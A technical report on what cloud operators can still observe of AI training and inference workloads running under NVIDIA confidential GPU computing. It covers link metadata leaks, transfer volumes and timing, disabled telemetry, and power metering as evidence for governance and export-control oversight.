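# What cloud operators can still see of a workload under confidential GPU computing

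## What does confidential GPU computing hide, and from whom?

Confidential computing is a set of hardware features that let someone run a program on another party's machine without that party being able to read the program or its data. It began in ordinary processors, and in 2023 NVIDIA extended it to graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work, starting with the H100.

Here, the customer is the party that rents machines and runs a workload on them, typically training an AI model or serving one to users. The provider is the cloud company or data-center operator that owns and operates the machines. The hypervisor is the provider's software that creates virtual machines and allocates hardware to them. On an ordinary server, the hypervisor can read everything inside those virtual machines, and so can anyone who controls it, such as a curious administrator or an intruder.

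Customers have long been able to encrypt files on a disk and traffic on a network, because nobody needs to read the data while it is stored or in transit. Data is harder to protect during computation because a processor normally needs it unencrypted. Cryptographic methods can compute on encrypted data, but Wang and Oswald (2024) point out in *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* that isolating the work in hardware is faster and easier to deploy, though it requires the customer to trust the manufacturer. Confidential GPU computing uses hardware isolation. The data is unencrypted somewhere in the machine, and the system is designed to keep the provider from accessing it there.

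### The confidential virtual machine

NVIDIA's confidential mode is a GPU setting that blocks the host machine from GPU memory and encrypts traffic to and from the GPU. It requires a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the main processor encrypts and isolates so that the hypervisor cannot read it. Intel calls this processor feature Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), and AMD calls its version Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV). NVIDIA recommends SEV-SNP, the later version of SEV, which also guards against tampering with memory.

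*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed outside examination of NVIDIA's system, describes how the processor protects the memory of confidential virtual machines. Each virtual machine gets its own temporary key. An engine in the processor's memory controller encrypts data on its way to the memory chips and decrypts it on the way back, so code inside the virtual machine reads and writes memory as usual. The hypervisor still controls when the virtual machine runs and how much memory it has, but can no longer read the data inside.

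Network cards, disks and GPUs normally read data directly from memory, but the processor now blocks their access to the private memory too. The customer's data therefore has to move from one protected area to another through parts of the system that the provider controls.

### One batch of data, from memory to GPU

Suppose the customer sends a batch of text for the GPU to process. The batch travels over an encrypted connection that ends inside the confidential virtual machine, so the provider's equipment handles only ciphertext. Software in the virtual machine then decrypts and prepares the batch in private memory.

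The GPU cannot read the batch there. NVIDIA's driver, running inside the virtual machine, encrypts the batch again with a key that it agreed on with the GPU at startup and that only the two of them hold. The driver writes the ciphertext to a staging buffer (often called a bounce buffer) in shared memory that the hypervisor can see. A copy engine on the GPU fetches the ciphertext over PCIe, the standard link between a processor and its devices. It then decrypts the batch, checks a tag to detect any alteration, and places the plaintext in a protected region of GPU memory, where the GPU's cores compute on it at full speed. Results return by the same path in reverse, as *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) describes.

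Both ends also keep a counter and include it in the encryption of every message. Two identical batches therefore look different on the link, and the receiver rejects a recorded message if someone resends it.

Gu and colleagues traced several of the paths between processor and GPU, but the software that moves the customer's own data is closed-source, so for that path they had to rely on what they call reasoned speculation. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, observed the decryption directly on a newer chip, the B200. They attached a probe to the decryption routine while copying 8.25 GiB off the GPU, and counted 17,505 calls that handled 8.44 GiB in total. That is about 517 KB a call, which matches the size of the staging buffer, so the bulk data does go through encryption. The probe cannot rule out that other data crosses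 the link unencrypted, and some of the bookkeeping around the transfers does.

The customer will first want evidence that the GPU is genuine and in confidential computing mode. Attestation provides this evidence in a report that identifies the device, firmware and software present and is signed with a key built into the hardware. The customer, or a service acting for the customer, compares the report with known good values before releasing secrets such as the key to a model's weights.

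### GPU memory is closed off, not encrypted

People often summarize confidential GPU computing by saying that data stays encrypted the whole time, including in GPU memory. Asad and Grunseid say this in their introduction, though their paper is a performance study that takes the security guarantee as given. Wang and Oswald also say that Hopper, the NVIDIA generation that includes the H100, encrypts memory.

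Code and data sit in the H100's memory as plaintext, as Gu and colleagues state, and are protected because the host cannot reach them. When the GPU starts in confidential mode, a firewall on the PCIe side blocks access to the protected region and to most of the GPU's control registers. To test the register protection, Gu and colleagues acted as the attacker and read the whole 16 MB window through which a host normally controls an H100, four bytes at a time, with confidential mode off and then on. With it off, 7.94% of the reads returned a value. With it on, 99.78% returned zero, 0.19% returned error codes, and only 1,042 of some four million locations still returned a value. Nobody outside NVIDIA knows what all of those 1,042 locations are for, and the researchers would like the company to explain.

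The H100's memory is left unencrypted because its chips sit in the same sealed package as the processor. Tapping the connection between them would mean opening the package, with a good chance of destroying it. A provider therefore can't read the data if it follows NVIDIA's rules or lacks a laboratory to attempt this. But the guarantee depends on the firewall that controls access to the memory. A flaw in the firewall could expose the data, since the data isn't also encrypted.

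*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes encryption on every path in and out of the GPU, but does not state that the B200, from the newer Blackwell generation, encrypts its own memory. Release notes from the same month (NVIDIA, 2025) state that another Blackwell product, the RTX PRO 6000 server card, encrypts traffic between the GPU and its external memory chips. The B200 entry has no such statement. The likeliest explanation is that NVIDIA encrypts memory where a probe could reach it and leaves it in plaintext inside the package, so that the B200 works like the H100. This is inferred from what the documents omit.

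### Several GPUs at once

Large models do not fit on one GPU. NVIDIA connects the GPUs in a server with NVLink, a separate, much faster link whose protection differs between GPU generations.

On Hopper, the multi-GPU option is a mode called protected PCIe. The provider assigns all eight GPUs in a server, and the four switches that connect them, to one confidential virtual machine. Data moving between the processor and the GPUs passes through staging buffers encrypted, but data moving between GPUs travels over NVLink unencrypted because NVIDIA dropped encryption there for speed. Since no other tenant shares those GPUs or switches, the unencrypted data is mostly exposed to someone who physically taps the links inside the server.

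Blackwell has encryption hardware built into NVLink, but it took a while to reach customers. Nertney and Mandakolathur described an eight-GPU mode with encrypted NVLink in August 2025, but that month's release notes still listed a limit of one B200 per virtual machine. A user later confirmed in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* that eight B200s were running with full NVLink encryption on a newer driver. By June 2026, Asad and Grunseid could measure the slowdown. Well-configured inference lost about 1 to 3% of its throughput, while training on eight GPUs lost 10 to 13%, all of it from encrypting the traffic between them. In the inference tests behind NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, which used the newer B300, throughput fell by between 1.0% and 7.5%.

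With a performance loss of only a few percent, a customer with valuable weights has little reason not to turn on confidential mode. If the mode halved performance, most customers would leave it off, and the provider could still look inside their workloads.

Blackwell can also avoid the staging buffer. With a compatible processor, the GPU can join the protected area directly, and the hardware encrypts data as it crosses the PCIe link. NVIDIA described this as a future option in August 2025, and the system Asad and Grunseid tested in 2026 still used staging buffers.

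The newest generation, Rubin, extends protection to a whole rack. NVIDIA describes a single security domain spanning 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and the links between them. NVIDIA also offers "confidential bare metal", in which the customer runs the entire machine and the infrastructure provider stays outside the trust boundary. The provider then presumably has no hypervisor on the machine and can't see what one could have observed.

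| Configuration | Processor–GPU link | GPU–GPU link | GPU memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, one GPU | Encrypted, staging buffer | None | Plaintext, host blocked |
| Hopper, protected PCIe (8 GPUs) | Encrypted, staging buffer | Unencrypted | Plaintext, host blocked |
| Blackwell B200 (up to 8 GPUs) | Encrypted, staging buffer or direct | Encrypted | Host blocked; no encryption documented |
| RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell (one GPU) | Encrypted, staging buffer | None | Encrypted external memory |
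| Rubin NVL72 (72 GPUs) | Inside the protected domain | Inside the protected domain | Protected; method not stated |

Much less is publicly known about other vendors' accelerators. VentureBeat mentions AMD's alternative to Rubin in its coverage of NVIDIA's rack, and researchers have published designs for confidential computing on other AI chips, including Graphcore's. None of these has had the outside scrutiny that Gu and colleagues gave the H100. It is still unclear whether a cloud provider can see more or less of a workload on AMD hardware than on NVIDIA's.

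### What the design promises, and what it leaves out

A threat model lists the attackers and attacks that a system should withstand. NVIDIA's assumes an attacker with roughly the powers of a malicious cloud provider. According to Gu and colleagues, this attacker may control the hypervisor, the host operating system and the boot firmware, use the server's management controller, try to load altered firmware onto the GPU, and watch or tamper with traffic on the links.

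Nertney and Mandakolathur list three goals for defending against this attacker. The host must not be able to read the customer's code and data (confidentiality) or alter them (integrity). Basic physical attacks, such as clipping an analyzer onto the PCIe link, must not leak them either. The third goal addresses a demonstrated risk, because researchers had reconstructed neural networks by capturing memory and PCIe traffic before such encryption was available.

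The integrity protection that stops sabotage also limits oversight. It prevents a provider from inserting a monitoring program into the customer's virtual machine to learn about a job, unless the customer agrees to install it.

Confidential GPU computing does not try to stop sophisticated physical attacks or guarantee availability. A provider can still cut the power, disconnect the network or refuse to start the virtual machine, so it can stop a job it has grown suspicious of even though it can't read it. The provider gains no data by doing this because the keys are lost.

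The goals also do not mention hiding that a job exists, how many GPUs it occupies or how long it runs. It is hard to see how they could, since the provider has to allocate the GPUs and bill for them. These facts are metadata, meaning information about a workload other than its content. Metadata also includes the workload's power draw and the volume and timing of its traffic. NVIDIA closes some routes by which metadata might reveal content. Confidential mode turns off the GPU's detailed performance counters because an observer could use them as a side channel, a physical or timing effect from which to infer something about the computation. It also limits the management controller to what Nertney and Mandakolathur call an "anonymous card health-only level of detail". These measures reduce the leakage but do not guarantee that the provider will learn nothing about the kind of work.

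A provider has both operational and legal reasons to want to know what kind of job a customer is running. The operational reasons arise because a training run and a chatbot service place different loads on power and cooling. On the legal side, the United States has since November 19, 2026 required export licenses for advanced chips in data centers that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, other arms-embargoed countries or Macau (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that issued the rule, presents it as a way to stop companies from getting around limits on chip shipments by renting the chips remotely. The rule also requires exporters to report certain shipments to US-owned data centers in five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore.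 A BIS rule from January 2026 requires applicants for some chip export licenses to list remote users with ties to China, Russia or six other jurisdictions, and requires the recipient of the chips to screen whoever logs in. All of these requirements depend on who the customer is and how much computing it gets, so a provider could comply largely from contracts and allocation records, without knowing whether a given job trains a model or runs one. Those records may not be enough to comply with a rule aimed specifically at training.

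### Training and inference

Training sets a model's weights, the numbers (often hundreds of billions of them) that determine its output. Each training step has three parts. In the forward pass, the GPUs run a batch of examples through the model and measure how far off its predictions are. In the backward pass, they go through the layers in reverse and work out how each weight contributed to the error, which takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. The optimizer update then changes the weights slightly. When many GPUs share the work, they also combine their results at every step, which produces heavy traffic between them at regular intervals. The job periodically saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, so that it doesn't lose weeks of work in a crash.

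Inference uses a finished model and has no backward pass or optimizer update. For a language model, it has two phases. During prefill, the GPU processes the user's whole prompt at once, which keeps its arithmetic units busy. During decode, it produces the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For each new token, the GPU rereads the weights from memory but does comparatively little arithmetic with them, so decode usually depends more on memory speed than on computing speed. The GPU also normally sends each new token back to the processor, making tiny transfers until the answer ends. Services handle many users together, and prefill for one often overlaps with decode for another.

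Some jobs include both training and inference. In reinforcement learning, now a large part of how companies build their models, the model generates many answers by ordinary decode, a program or another model scores them, and an optimizer then updates the model's weights. Such a job spends long stretches doing the same work as a chatbot service, even though it is a training job.

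## What can the host still read on the link between processor and GPU?

On the systems in use today, traffic between a confidential virtual machine and its GPU goes through shared memory that the hypervisor can read. The customer's data is encrypted before it gets there. But the driver also has to give the GPU the data's location, its size and a signal to start work, and some of that information sits beside the encrypted data in plaintext. Gu and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University traced these exchanges on an H100.

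Their server had two AMD processors with SEV-SNP and eight H100s. Confidential mode on that server did not yet support several GPUs at once, so they assigned one H100 to a confidential virtual machine with 64 GB of memory. They tested two such machines, with different versions of Linux and NVIDIA's driver. The researchers added logging to the parts of the driver that run inside the operating system, whose source code NVIDIA publishes. For the closed part, which runs inside the customer's program, they swapped in a modified encryption library and recorded how the driver used it.

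For the GPU's command queue, they also acted as the cloud provider and dumped the shared memory from the hypervisor. On most other paths, their evidence comes from inside the virtual machine and shows what the driver leaves unprotected in shared memory. A host could presumably read that data too, but they don't report trying.

### Six paths across the link

The driver and an H100 set up 44 separate keys at startup for different types and directions of traffic. The researchers found six paths that use these keys.

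| Path | What it carries | What stays exposed | Confidentiality, as Gu and colleagues judge it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands to the control processor | Requests to set up and manage the GPU | Queue headers, pointers, memory addresses | Confirmed leak |
| Small transfers via the control processor | The driver's own reads and writes of GPU memory | Timing that depends on size | Low risk |
| Memory faults | Reports of failed memory accesses | A pointer that moves with each fault | Low risk |
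| Unified memory | Page moves and address-table updates | The setup channel's queue and completion signals | Confirmed leak |
| Memory scrubbing | Orders to erase freed memory | The orders and the completion signals | Confirmed leak |
| CUDA | The customer's data, code and work submissions | Unknown | Unknown |

The GPU contains a small control processor, which NVIDIA calls the GPU System Processor, that handles setup and resource management. The driver writes commands for it into a queue in shared memory and reads its replies from a second queue. Encryption covers the contents of each message but not its header, which holds a sequence number, a checksum and a count of the slots the message fills. The pointers to the next item to read or write are also in plaintext, as is a table of every slot's memory address.

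The host can therefore see how many commands the driver has sent, and when. Sometimes it can also tell which type of command was sent. NVIDIA's development kit defines 1,588 types, and the host can identify the type "with high accuracy" when a message fills more than one slot, though the researchers give no figure. The host can't change a command's contents without detection, but it can change the pointers, which might make the GPU repeat, reorder or skip commands, so integrity protection is also incomplete.

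A provider could probably learn little about the job from this. According to the researchers, the closed part of the driver interacts with the open part mainly when a program starts, when it creates channels and fetches keys, and when it cleans up its memory. If so, the command queue is busy at the beginning and end of a job and fairly quiet in between, whatever the job is.

The timing of the small transfers leaks some information about their size. Gu and colleagues intercepted all 4,394 of them over the life of one virtual machine, 453 reads and 3,941 writes, and compared how long they took. Size made little difference between 8 and 256 bytes, because most of the time went to the fixed overhead of making the request, but transfers of 4,096 bytes took clearly longer. Someone who timed requests and replies in the queue could therefore tell the 4,096-byte transfers from those of 256 bytes or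 less. These transfers carry the driver's bookkeeping, while a model's weights travel another way. Even if all 4,394 had been the largest size, they would total only 18 MB.

The host can read the fault pointer through the GPU's control registers, where NVIDIA reuses a register that otherwise counts memory accesses. At least one of the openings in the firewall therefore has a known purpose. The researchers' register scan found 1,042 locations that still returned nonzero values. This count is better read as a minimum, because a blocked register returns zero and so does an open one that contains zero, such as a fault pointer before any fault has occurred.

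Gu and colleagues rate the fault pointer low-risk because faults are rare. This is true of most programs, where a fault usually means a bug. But in programs that use unified memory, the processor and GPU share one address space, and a fault is the normal way for the GPU to fetch a page that is still in processor memory. *Dissecting Performance Overheads of Confidential Computing on GPU-based Systems* (Yang, Sonji and Jog, 2025) explains this process. For such a program, the pointer would presumably move all the time and give the host a running count of page fetches. Few customers are likely to run AI jobs this way in confidential mode, because the same study found that encrypted paging slows these programs drastically.

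Unified memory also has a fairly harmless leak. The driver first opens a setup channel to a security processor on the GPU and uses it to create 16 pairs of working channels. The setup channel's queue, pointer and completion signals (memory locations that the GPU updates when it finishes something) are all unprotected, but its commands are a fixed sequence that contains no secrets, and the GPU checks their signatures. The working channels carry the sensitive traffic. They keep their queues in protected GPU memory and encrypt whatever passes through shared memory.

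The host can learn more from memory scrubbing. When the driver frees GPU memory, it orders the security processor to overwrite that memory. The driver signs these orders to prevent tampering but does not encrypt them, so the host can read them. For a large region, the driver splits the job into chunks, and the GPU signals after each one. The security processor can decrypt but not encrypt, so these signals are unprotected. The researchers don't know why NVIDIA built the processor this way. They also found a data key for this channel that no code uses yet, perhaps in preparation for encrypting the orders.

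This leak probably reveals more about a workload than any other confirmed leak. The host should be able to see when a job frees memory and, from the number of chunks, estimate roughly how much. A service that keeps swapping models would free tens of gigabytes at each swap, while a program that keeps its memory for weeks would produce one large scrub at the end. Gu and colleagues did not test whether a host could tell such jobs apart.

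The remaining path is CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for running programs on its GPUs, which carries the training data, the weights, the customer's code and the instructions to run it. The researchers could see the closed driver fetch keys for the copy engines and the security processor, but could not see how it queues work. They expect the queues to sit in protected GPU memory or to stay encrypted in the staging buffer, but they mark the path as unknown. The well-documented paths carry the least of the workload. The researchers would like NVIDIA to encrypt the exposed headers and even out the timing, but neither change would affect the largest signal on the link, which is the amount of data.

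### Encryption does not hide volume

NVIDIA encrypts transfers with AES-GCM, a widely used method that scrambles data without padding it. The output is as long as the input, plus a tag that lets the receiver detect tampering. McGrew (2008), in *An Interface and Algorithms for Authenticated Encryption*, the internet standard that defines its common form, gives the difference as exactly 16 bytes. For a transfer that the driver splits into *n* messages,

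visible bytes = data bytes + 16 × *n*.

Asad and Grunseid observed messages of about 517 KB on a B200. At that size, 140 GB of data takes about 271,000 messages, and their tags come to 4.3 MB, or 0.003% of the total. In the same probe, the driver decrypted about 2% more data than the program copied, and the tags account for almost none of the difference. Someone counting ciphertext would still get the volume right to within a few percent.

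The host may also be able to tell GPU traffic from other traffic. Asad and Grunseid found that disk and network data go through the operating system's general staging area, while the NVIDIA driver manages separate buffers for the GPU. When a customer loads a model from storage, the provider should therefore see about the same number of bytes twice, first from the disk or network and then to the GPU. Neither study counted bytes from the host's side, so this too is an inference.

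Converting a volume into a duration requires the speed of the link. Asad and Grunseid's benchmark is useful here because they ran each workload with confidential computing on and then off, using the same GPUs and disks in one server with eight B200s. The only differences were the GPU's confidential mode and whether the virtual machine was confidential. They also rebooted before each clean measurement, because earlier programs can leave a GPU in a bad state. One early run without a reboot had shown a 16% slowdown on a workload where the true figure was 2%.

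On a single B200 in confidential mode, the transfer rate depended strongly on transfer size. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Transfer size | Rate (GB/s) | Time per transfer, approx. |
|---|---|---|
| 4 KB | 0.13 | 31 µs |
| 64 KB | 1.86 | 34 µs |
| 256 KB | 4.93 | 52 µs |
| 1 MB | 7.21 | 140 µs |
| 16 MB | 9.41 | 1.7 ms |
| 64 MB | 9.64 | 6.6 ms |

A 4 KB transfer takes nearly as long as a 64 KB one because fixed overhead takes up most of the time in both. Above 1 MB, encryption limits throughput to roughly 10 GB/s.

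A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 2 bytes each, has 140 GB of weights, which fit in one B200. Loading them at 10 GB/s takes about 14 seconds. The provider would see encrypted data flow to the GPU at full speed during that time and then drop to very little, because the weights normally stay in GPU memory.

The 14-second figure is much less reliable than the 140 GB one. Elsewhere in the same paper, Asad and Grunseid give a processor-to-GPU rate of 3.5 GB/s, at which loading would take 40 seconds, and they don't explain the difference. Yang and colleagues measured about 3 GB/s on an H100. Yin and Wang (2026) found in *The Serialized Bridge*, a study of Blackwell GPUs, that the software affects the rate even more than the chip does. On a B300, a program with one CUDA context (a session on the GPU) reached 11.26 GB/s, and adding streams of work within a context did not raise the rate.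 Several processes, each with its own context, reached 34 GB/s together.

Yin and Wang then loaded the same 59 GiB model in several ways. A popular inference program's default loader took 287 seconds. A loader they wrote for confidential mode, with a pool of sessions prepared in advance, took 8.4 seconds. A provider that estimated the model's size from the duration of the burst could therefore be off by a factor of 34, but counting bytes would give the same answer for both loaders.

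The host still can't work out the number of parameters from the number of bytes alone, because developers increasingly store weights in fewer bits. For example, 140 GB could be 70 billion parameters at 2 bytes each, 140 billion at 1 byte or 280 billion at half a byte. The model in Yin and Wang's test, GPT-OSS-120B, has about 120 billion parameters in those 59 GiB. A provider that assumed 2 bytes per parameter would have guessed 32 billion.

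Large transfers also happen for reasons other than loading a model. An inference service keeps intermediate results for text it has already processed, called the KV cache, and may move them to processor memory when the GPU's memory fills up. In one of Yin and Wang's tests, the default settings moved 2.3 GiB out this way. When they set the software to save only blocks it had encountered at least twice, this fell to 2.3 MB, though the service was doing the same work. A provider should therefore be careful about reading a large outgoing burst as a training checkpoint.

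### What crosses the link at every step

After loading, the remaining traffic consists of small, frequent transfers, and their effect on performance gives some idea of their volume. In Asad and Grunseid's inference tests, confidential mode reduced throughput by 34 to 39% for an 8-billion-parameter model on one GPU with an unmodified inference program. The program normally copies each batch of new tokens back to the processor while the GPU starts the next step. In confidential mode, that copy goes through the staging buffer and holds up the next step, and GPU utilization fell from 74% to 57% at the highest load. With patches that moved the copy to a separate thread, the loss on another model was typically around 1% or less. A larger model lost 1.5% across four GPUs, and 2.8% and 3.6% across eight GPUs in two sessions of five repeats. Many of their other figures come from single runs, which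 they say can be off by about two percentage points.

The heaviest communication in a single-server training run is between GPUs. It goes over NVLink and never enters the host's memory, so the host can't see it on the link between processor and GPU. Encrypting this traffic slowed training on eight GPUs. A step of a 41-billion-parameter model took 15.8 seconds instead of 13.95 (13% longer), and a step of a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its weights for each token, took 2.40 seconds instead of 2.16 (11% longer). With 8-bit arithmetic, the increase was 24%.

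During a run, the processor mostly sends the GPU instructions. A kernel is a small program that the GPU's cores run together, such as one matrix multiplication. The processor submits a kernel to the GPU each time the software needs to run one. Asad and Grunseid measured 3.45 microseconds per submission with confidential mode off and 15.7 with it on. Waiting for the GPU to finish took no longer than before. With all eight GPUs in one confidential machine, each submission took about 31 microseconds.

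They then wrote a test program that imitates one decode step of a language model, with 36 layers and about 181 kernel launches. When the processor submitted each kernel separately, a step took 2.64 milliseconds normally and 6.36 in confidential mode, or about 21 extra microseconds per launch. Their basic measurement was 12 microseconds, so their rule of thumb (12 microseconds times the number of submissions) looks like a lower bound.

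The second version used a CUDA graph, which is a recording of a sequence of kernels that the processor can start with one command. The step then took 2.50 milliseconds normally and 2.59 milliseconds in confidential mode. Nearly all of the slowdown disappeared along with the 180 or so extra submissions.

How work is submitted to the GPU should affect what the host can see. If every submission leaves some trace in shared memory or on the link, separate launches produce about 181 traces per decode step, and their timing might reflect the number of layers or the type of model. Putting the whole step in one graph would leave one submission and one small copy of the resulting tokens. The provider could still count steps, but would learn little about what happens inside them. This is an inference from the performance figures. Asad and Grunseid counted submissions on the customer's side, and nobody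 appears to have counted the matching events from the host.

Actual inference software falls between these two cases. When Asad and Grunseid ran vLLM, a widely used program, it split its graph at every attention layer, and they inferred from the slowdown that it made about 185 submissions per step. With graphs turned off, confidential mode added roughly 13 times as much delay to each step, so even a split graph seems to remove most of the submissions. Customers will probably reduce the number further to gain speed, which would also give the provider a less detailed view. Asad and Grunseid recommend capturing as much as possible in graphs, and NVIDIA also advises putting more work into each launch.

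A quiet link is poor evidence that the GPU is idle. To test raw computing speed, Yin and Wang chained 96,000 matrix multiplications into one graph on a B300. The graph ran for seven seconds, equally fast with and without confidential mode, and the processor and GPU did not synchronize between multiplications. A provider watching only this link might have thought the GPU was idle when it was fully busy. No real service runs like that, because users expect their tokens to arrive one after another.

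### Three accounts of how work reaches the GPU

Whether the host can count submissions depends on the route they take, and the sources disagree about that route. Asad and Grunseid write that every kernel submission goes through the encrypted command channel to the control processor. They base this on traces of calls into the driver and cite Gu and colleagues in support. But Gu and colleagues write that the control processor communicates only with the part of the driver inside the operating system, while kernel launches happen in the closed CUDA part, where the operating system can't see them, and probably go through the security processor or another protected channel. For Intel's TDX, Yang and colleagues write that when the driver sends the GPU a command, including a kernel launch, the virtual machine makes a call that ends up with the host's hypervisor, which handles it.

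These accounts differ on whether the host can count launches. If Yang and colleagues are right, the hypervisor takes part in every launch and could count them. On Asad and Grunseid's account, each launch would add an entry to the queue with the plaintext headers, and the host could count those entries. If Gu and colleagues' guess is correct, the queue is hidden, and the host might see only a little ciphertext appear in a buffer. The studies used different processors, GPUs and driver versions, so more than one account could be correct for the machine it describes. Running a known number of launches and looking for them from the hypervisor would settle the question, but none of these studies reports such an experiment.

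Researchers also disagree about whether launches cause the slowdown in inference. Yin and Wang profiled a 26% slowdown on a B300 and traced 1.54 of the 1.56 seconds to 1,138 small copies from the processor to the GPU. Each copy took 1.39 milliseconds on average, instead of the usual 0.03. Launch overhead did not explain the slowdown in their tests. What the provider can see is better understood for copies than for launches. Copies pass through the staging buffer, so the host can see them whether or not launches slow inference.

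Some copying also remains after every optimization that Yin and Wang tried. In their simplest schedule, each decode step ends with one copy of about 512 bytes from the GPU, containing the new tokens for 128 simultaneous requests at 4 bytes per request. If the driver doesn't pad such copies, their length would reveal how many requests the service is handling at once, and their frequency how fast it is producing tokens. Yin and Wang were studying performance and did not check whether this is visible from outside.

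Much of this depends on the staging buffer, which may not be permanent. Gu and colleagues note that Linux gained its first support for encrypting the PCIe link in hardware in February 2026, with more to follow. Once the GPU can read the customer's private memory directly, queues and headers would no longer need to sit in memory that the hypervisor can read. The bytes would still cross the link, but the provider would need a hardware traffic counter or an analyzer on the link to count them.

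## Which of the provider's measuring instruments still work?

A provider also has sources of information other than the link between processor and GPU, such as billing records and power meters. Heim, Fist and colleagues argued in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that a provider can use such information to work out what type of workload a customer is running and how much computation it uses, without looking at anything confidential. They wanted regulators to rely on this, for example to check whether a customer had failed to report a large training run.

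Heim and colleagues report that providers already hold most of the data they would need. Providers keep billing records, and they monitor power and network traffic to keep their machines healthy. Six commercial providers told the researchers that they often also collect more detailed readings from individual servers, such as how busy the GPUs are, to improve their services. The interviews ran from October 2023 to February 2024, and NVIDIA moved its confidential mode from early access to general release in that final month, so the inventory mostly describes machines without confidential mode. The paper discusses confidential computing mainly as a way for customers to prove facts about their jobs, but confidential computing also removes some of the readings the paper lists.

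### Readings that depend on the GPU driver

Operators usually check how busy a GPU is through its driver. NVIDIA's management library, NVML, returns utilization, memory use, temperature, power and other readings, which update tens of times a second according to *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026). The library still works in confidential mode, but only inside the confidential virtual machine, because the driver runs there. In its operations guide, NVIDIA (2025) tells providers not to install the driver on the host. A placeholder driver normally hides the GPU from the host's operating system, and if the host's own driver takes control of the GPU, the customer can't use it.

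Confidential mode is only part of the reason a provider loses access to GPU readings. Whenever a provider hands a whole GPU to a virtual machine, only the driver in that virtual machine has access to it, with or without encryption. Heim and colleagues also rate GPU utilization as difficult to collect when a customer rents a bare machine. A provider gets the readings if it runs the operating system itself or if the customer agrees to run a monitoring program. On an ordinary virtual machine, the provider could at least inspect the memory to check that the program was working properly. On a confidential one, it has to trust the customer.

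Readings reported by software are a weak basis for oversight. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* warns that whoever controls the software can invent them, or replay those of a permitted job while running a hidden one. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) presents a training detector that uses NVML readings, but a provider could use it on a confidential machine only with the customer's cooperation.

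Performance counters, the GPU circuits that count events such as executed instructions, are a bigger loss. In full confidential mode, NVIDIA disables them for everyone, including the customer. Heim and colleagues point out that these counters would measure the number of operations directly. Counts for each number format would also help distinguish AI from most scientific computing, since AI jobs tend to use lower precision. But collecting this much detail about one customer would have been unusual even in 2024.

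A provider could try to get the counters back by putting the H100 in developer mode, which turns them on. NVIDIA explains that the host controls the GPU's confidential computing mode. Changing the mode requires a reset that wipes the GPU's memory, so the provider would have to do it before the job started. The customer's attestation check would then fail, because the GPU identifies itself as being in developer mode. But a customer who skipped attestation could run a whole job with the counters on and not notice. According to NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes, the driver in full confidential mode refuses work until someone marks the GPU as ready, normally after attestation, while in developer mode the GPU is already marked as ready.

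Profilers and fine timers are also restricted. Asad and Grunseid found on their B200s that NVIDIA's profiler starts in confidential mode but switches off its tracing of GPU kernels. The standard timers for measuring intervals in the GPU's work can return negative values. Asad and Grunseid say that NVIDIA deliberately disabled both to stop protected data from leaking through them. However, NVIDIA lists the timers in its release notes as unsupported and might enable them later. Customers can work around this, for example by reading a different clock on the GPU. Providers could not normally run these tools on a customer's GPU, but in confidential mode they also can't get a kernel profile from the customer as evidence of what a production job does.

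Two other items on Heim and colleagues' list are the traffic between a server's GPUs and whether the weights in GPU memory are changing. On Hopper servers in protected PCIe mode, the switches that carry this traffic belong to the customer's virtual machine along with the GPUs, so the provider presumably loses access to the switches' counters too. Changing weights would be close to direct evidence of an optimizer update. Providers had no way to observe such changes in 2024, and confidential mode now blocks the host's access to that memory.

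### What the management controller still reports

Servers have a small separate computer, the baseboard management controller, that lets technicians monitor and repair them remotely. It has its own network connection and doesn't depend on the customer's operating system. On an ordinary server, it can report each GPU's temperature and performance counters, according to Nertney and Mandakolathur. In confidential mode, it can report only the card's health.

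No public document specifies which readings count as "health." The white paper does not list them, and neither the release notes nor the operations guide mentions a change to the controller's readings. NVIDIA's *Collateral References* lists a specification for managing eight-GPU Hopper boards this way and a catalog of telemetry for data-center products, but it gives only their document numbers on NVOnline, NVIDIA's partner portal.

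The documentation for whole servers is more open, but it isn't specific to confidential mode. NVIDIA's *Redfish APIs Support* page for the DGX B200, one of its own eight-GPU servers, lists power, temperature and cooling sensors, event logs, the GPU power limit and the ability to cap power. The equivalent page for the newer DGX B300 has the same list. Sensors on the server's power supplies and fans have no obvious connection to customer data, so they very likely keep working. GPU temperature readings probably do too, since the server needs them to control cooling. Power readings for each GPU may or may not remain available, because they help keep hardware healthy but also reveal something about the work. A provider with a confidential server could check by querying its controller, but nobody seems to have published an inventory of the results.

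### Power meters

A provider can measure electricity use without NVIDIA's permission by putting a meter on the server's supply or on the rack. Nothing that happens inside the GPU can switch that meter off. Many operators have to measure electricity use for the whole building anyway. Heim and colleagues note that European rules require data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of computing capacity to report their energy use and data traffic.

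How much a provider can learn from a meter depends partly on how often it reads the meter. A monitoring system on the French supercomputer Jean Zay collects readings every 10 seconds, according to *Energy-Aware Computing in the Year 2026* (2026). At that rate, a provider would get one or two readings during the 15.8-second training step that Asad and Grunseid measured for a 41-billion-parameter model. It could not distinguish individual decode steps, which took between 13 and 22 milliseconds for one model in their tests under confidential computing.

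Special equipment can take readings far more often. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses current traces from an H200, sampled 10 million times a second, enough for more than 100,000 readings in one of those decode steps. That H200 is a plug-in card with its own power cable, which makes a probe fairly easy to attach. The eight-GPU boards in large training servers have no separate power cable for each GPU, so a provider would probably need the manufacturer's cooperation to get the same detail.

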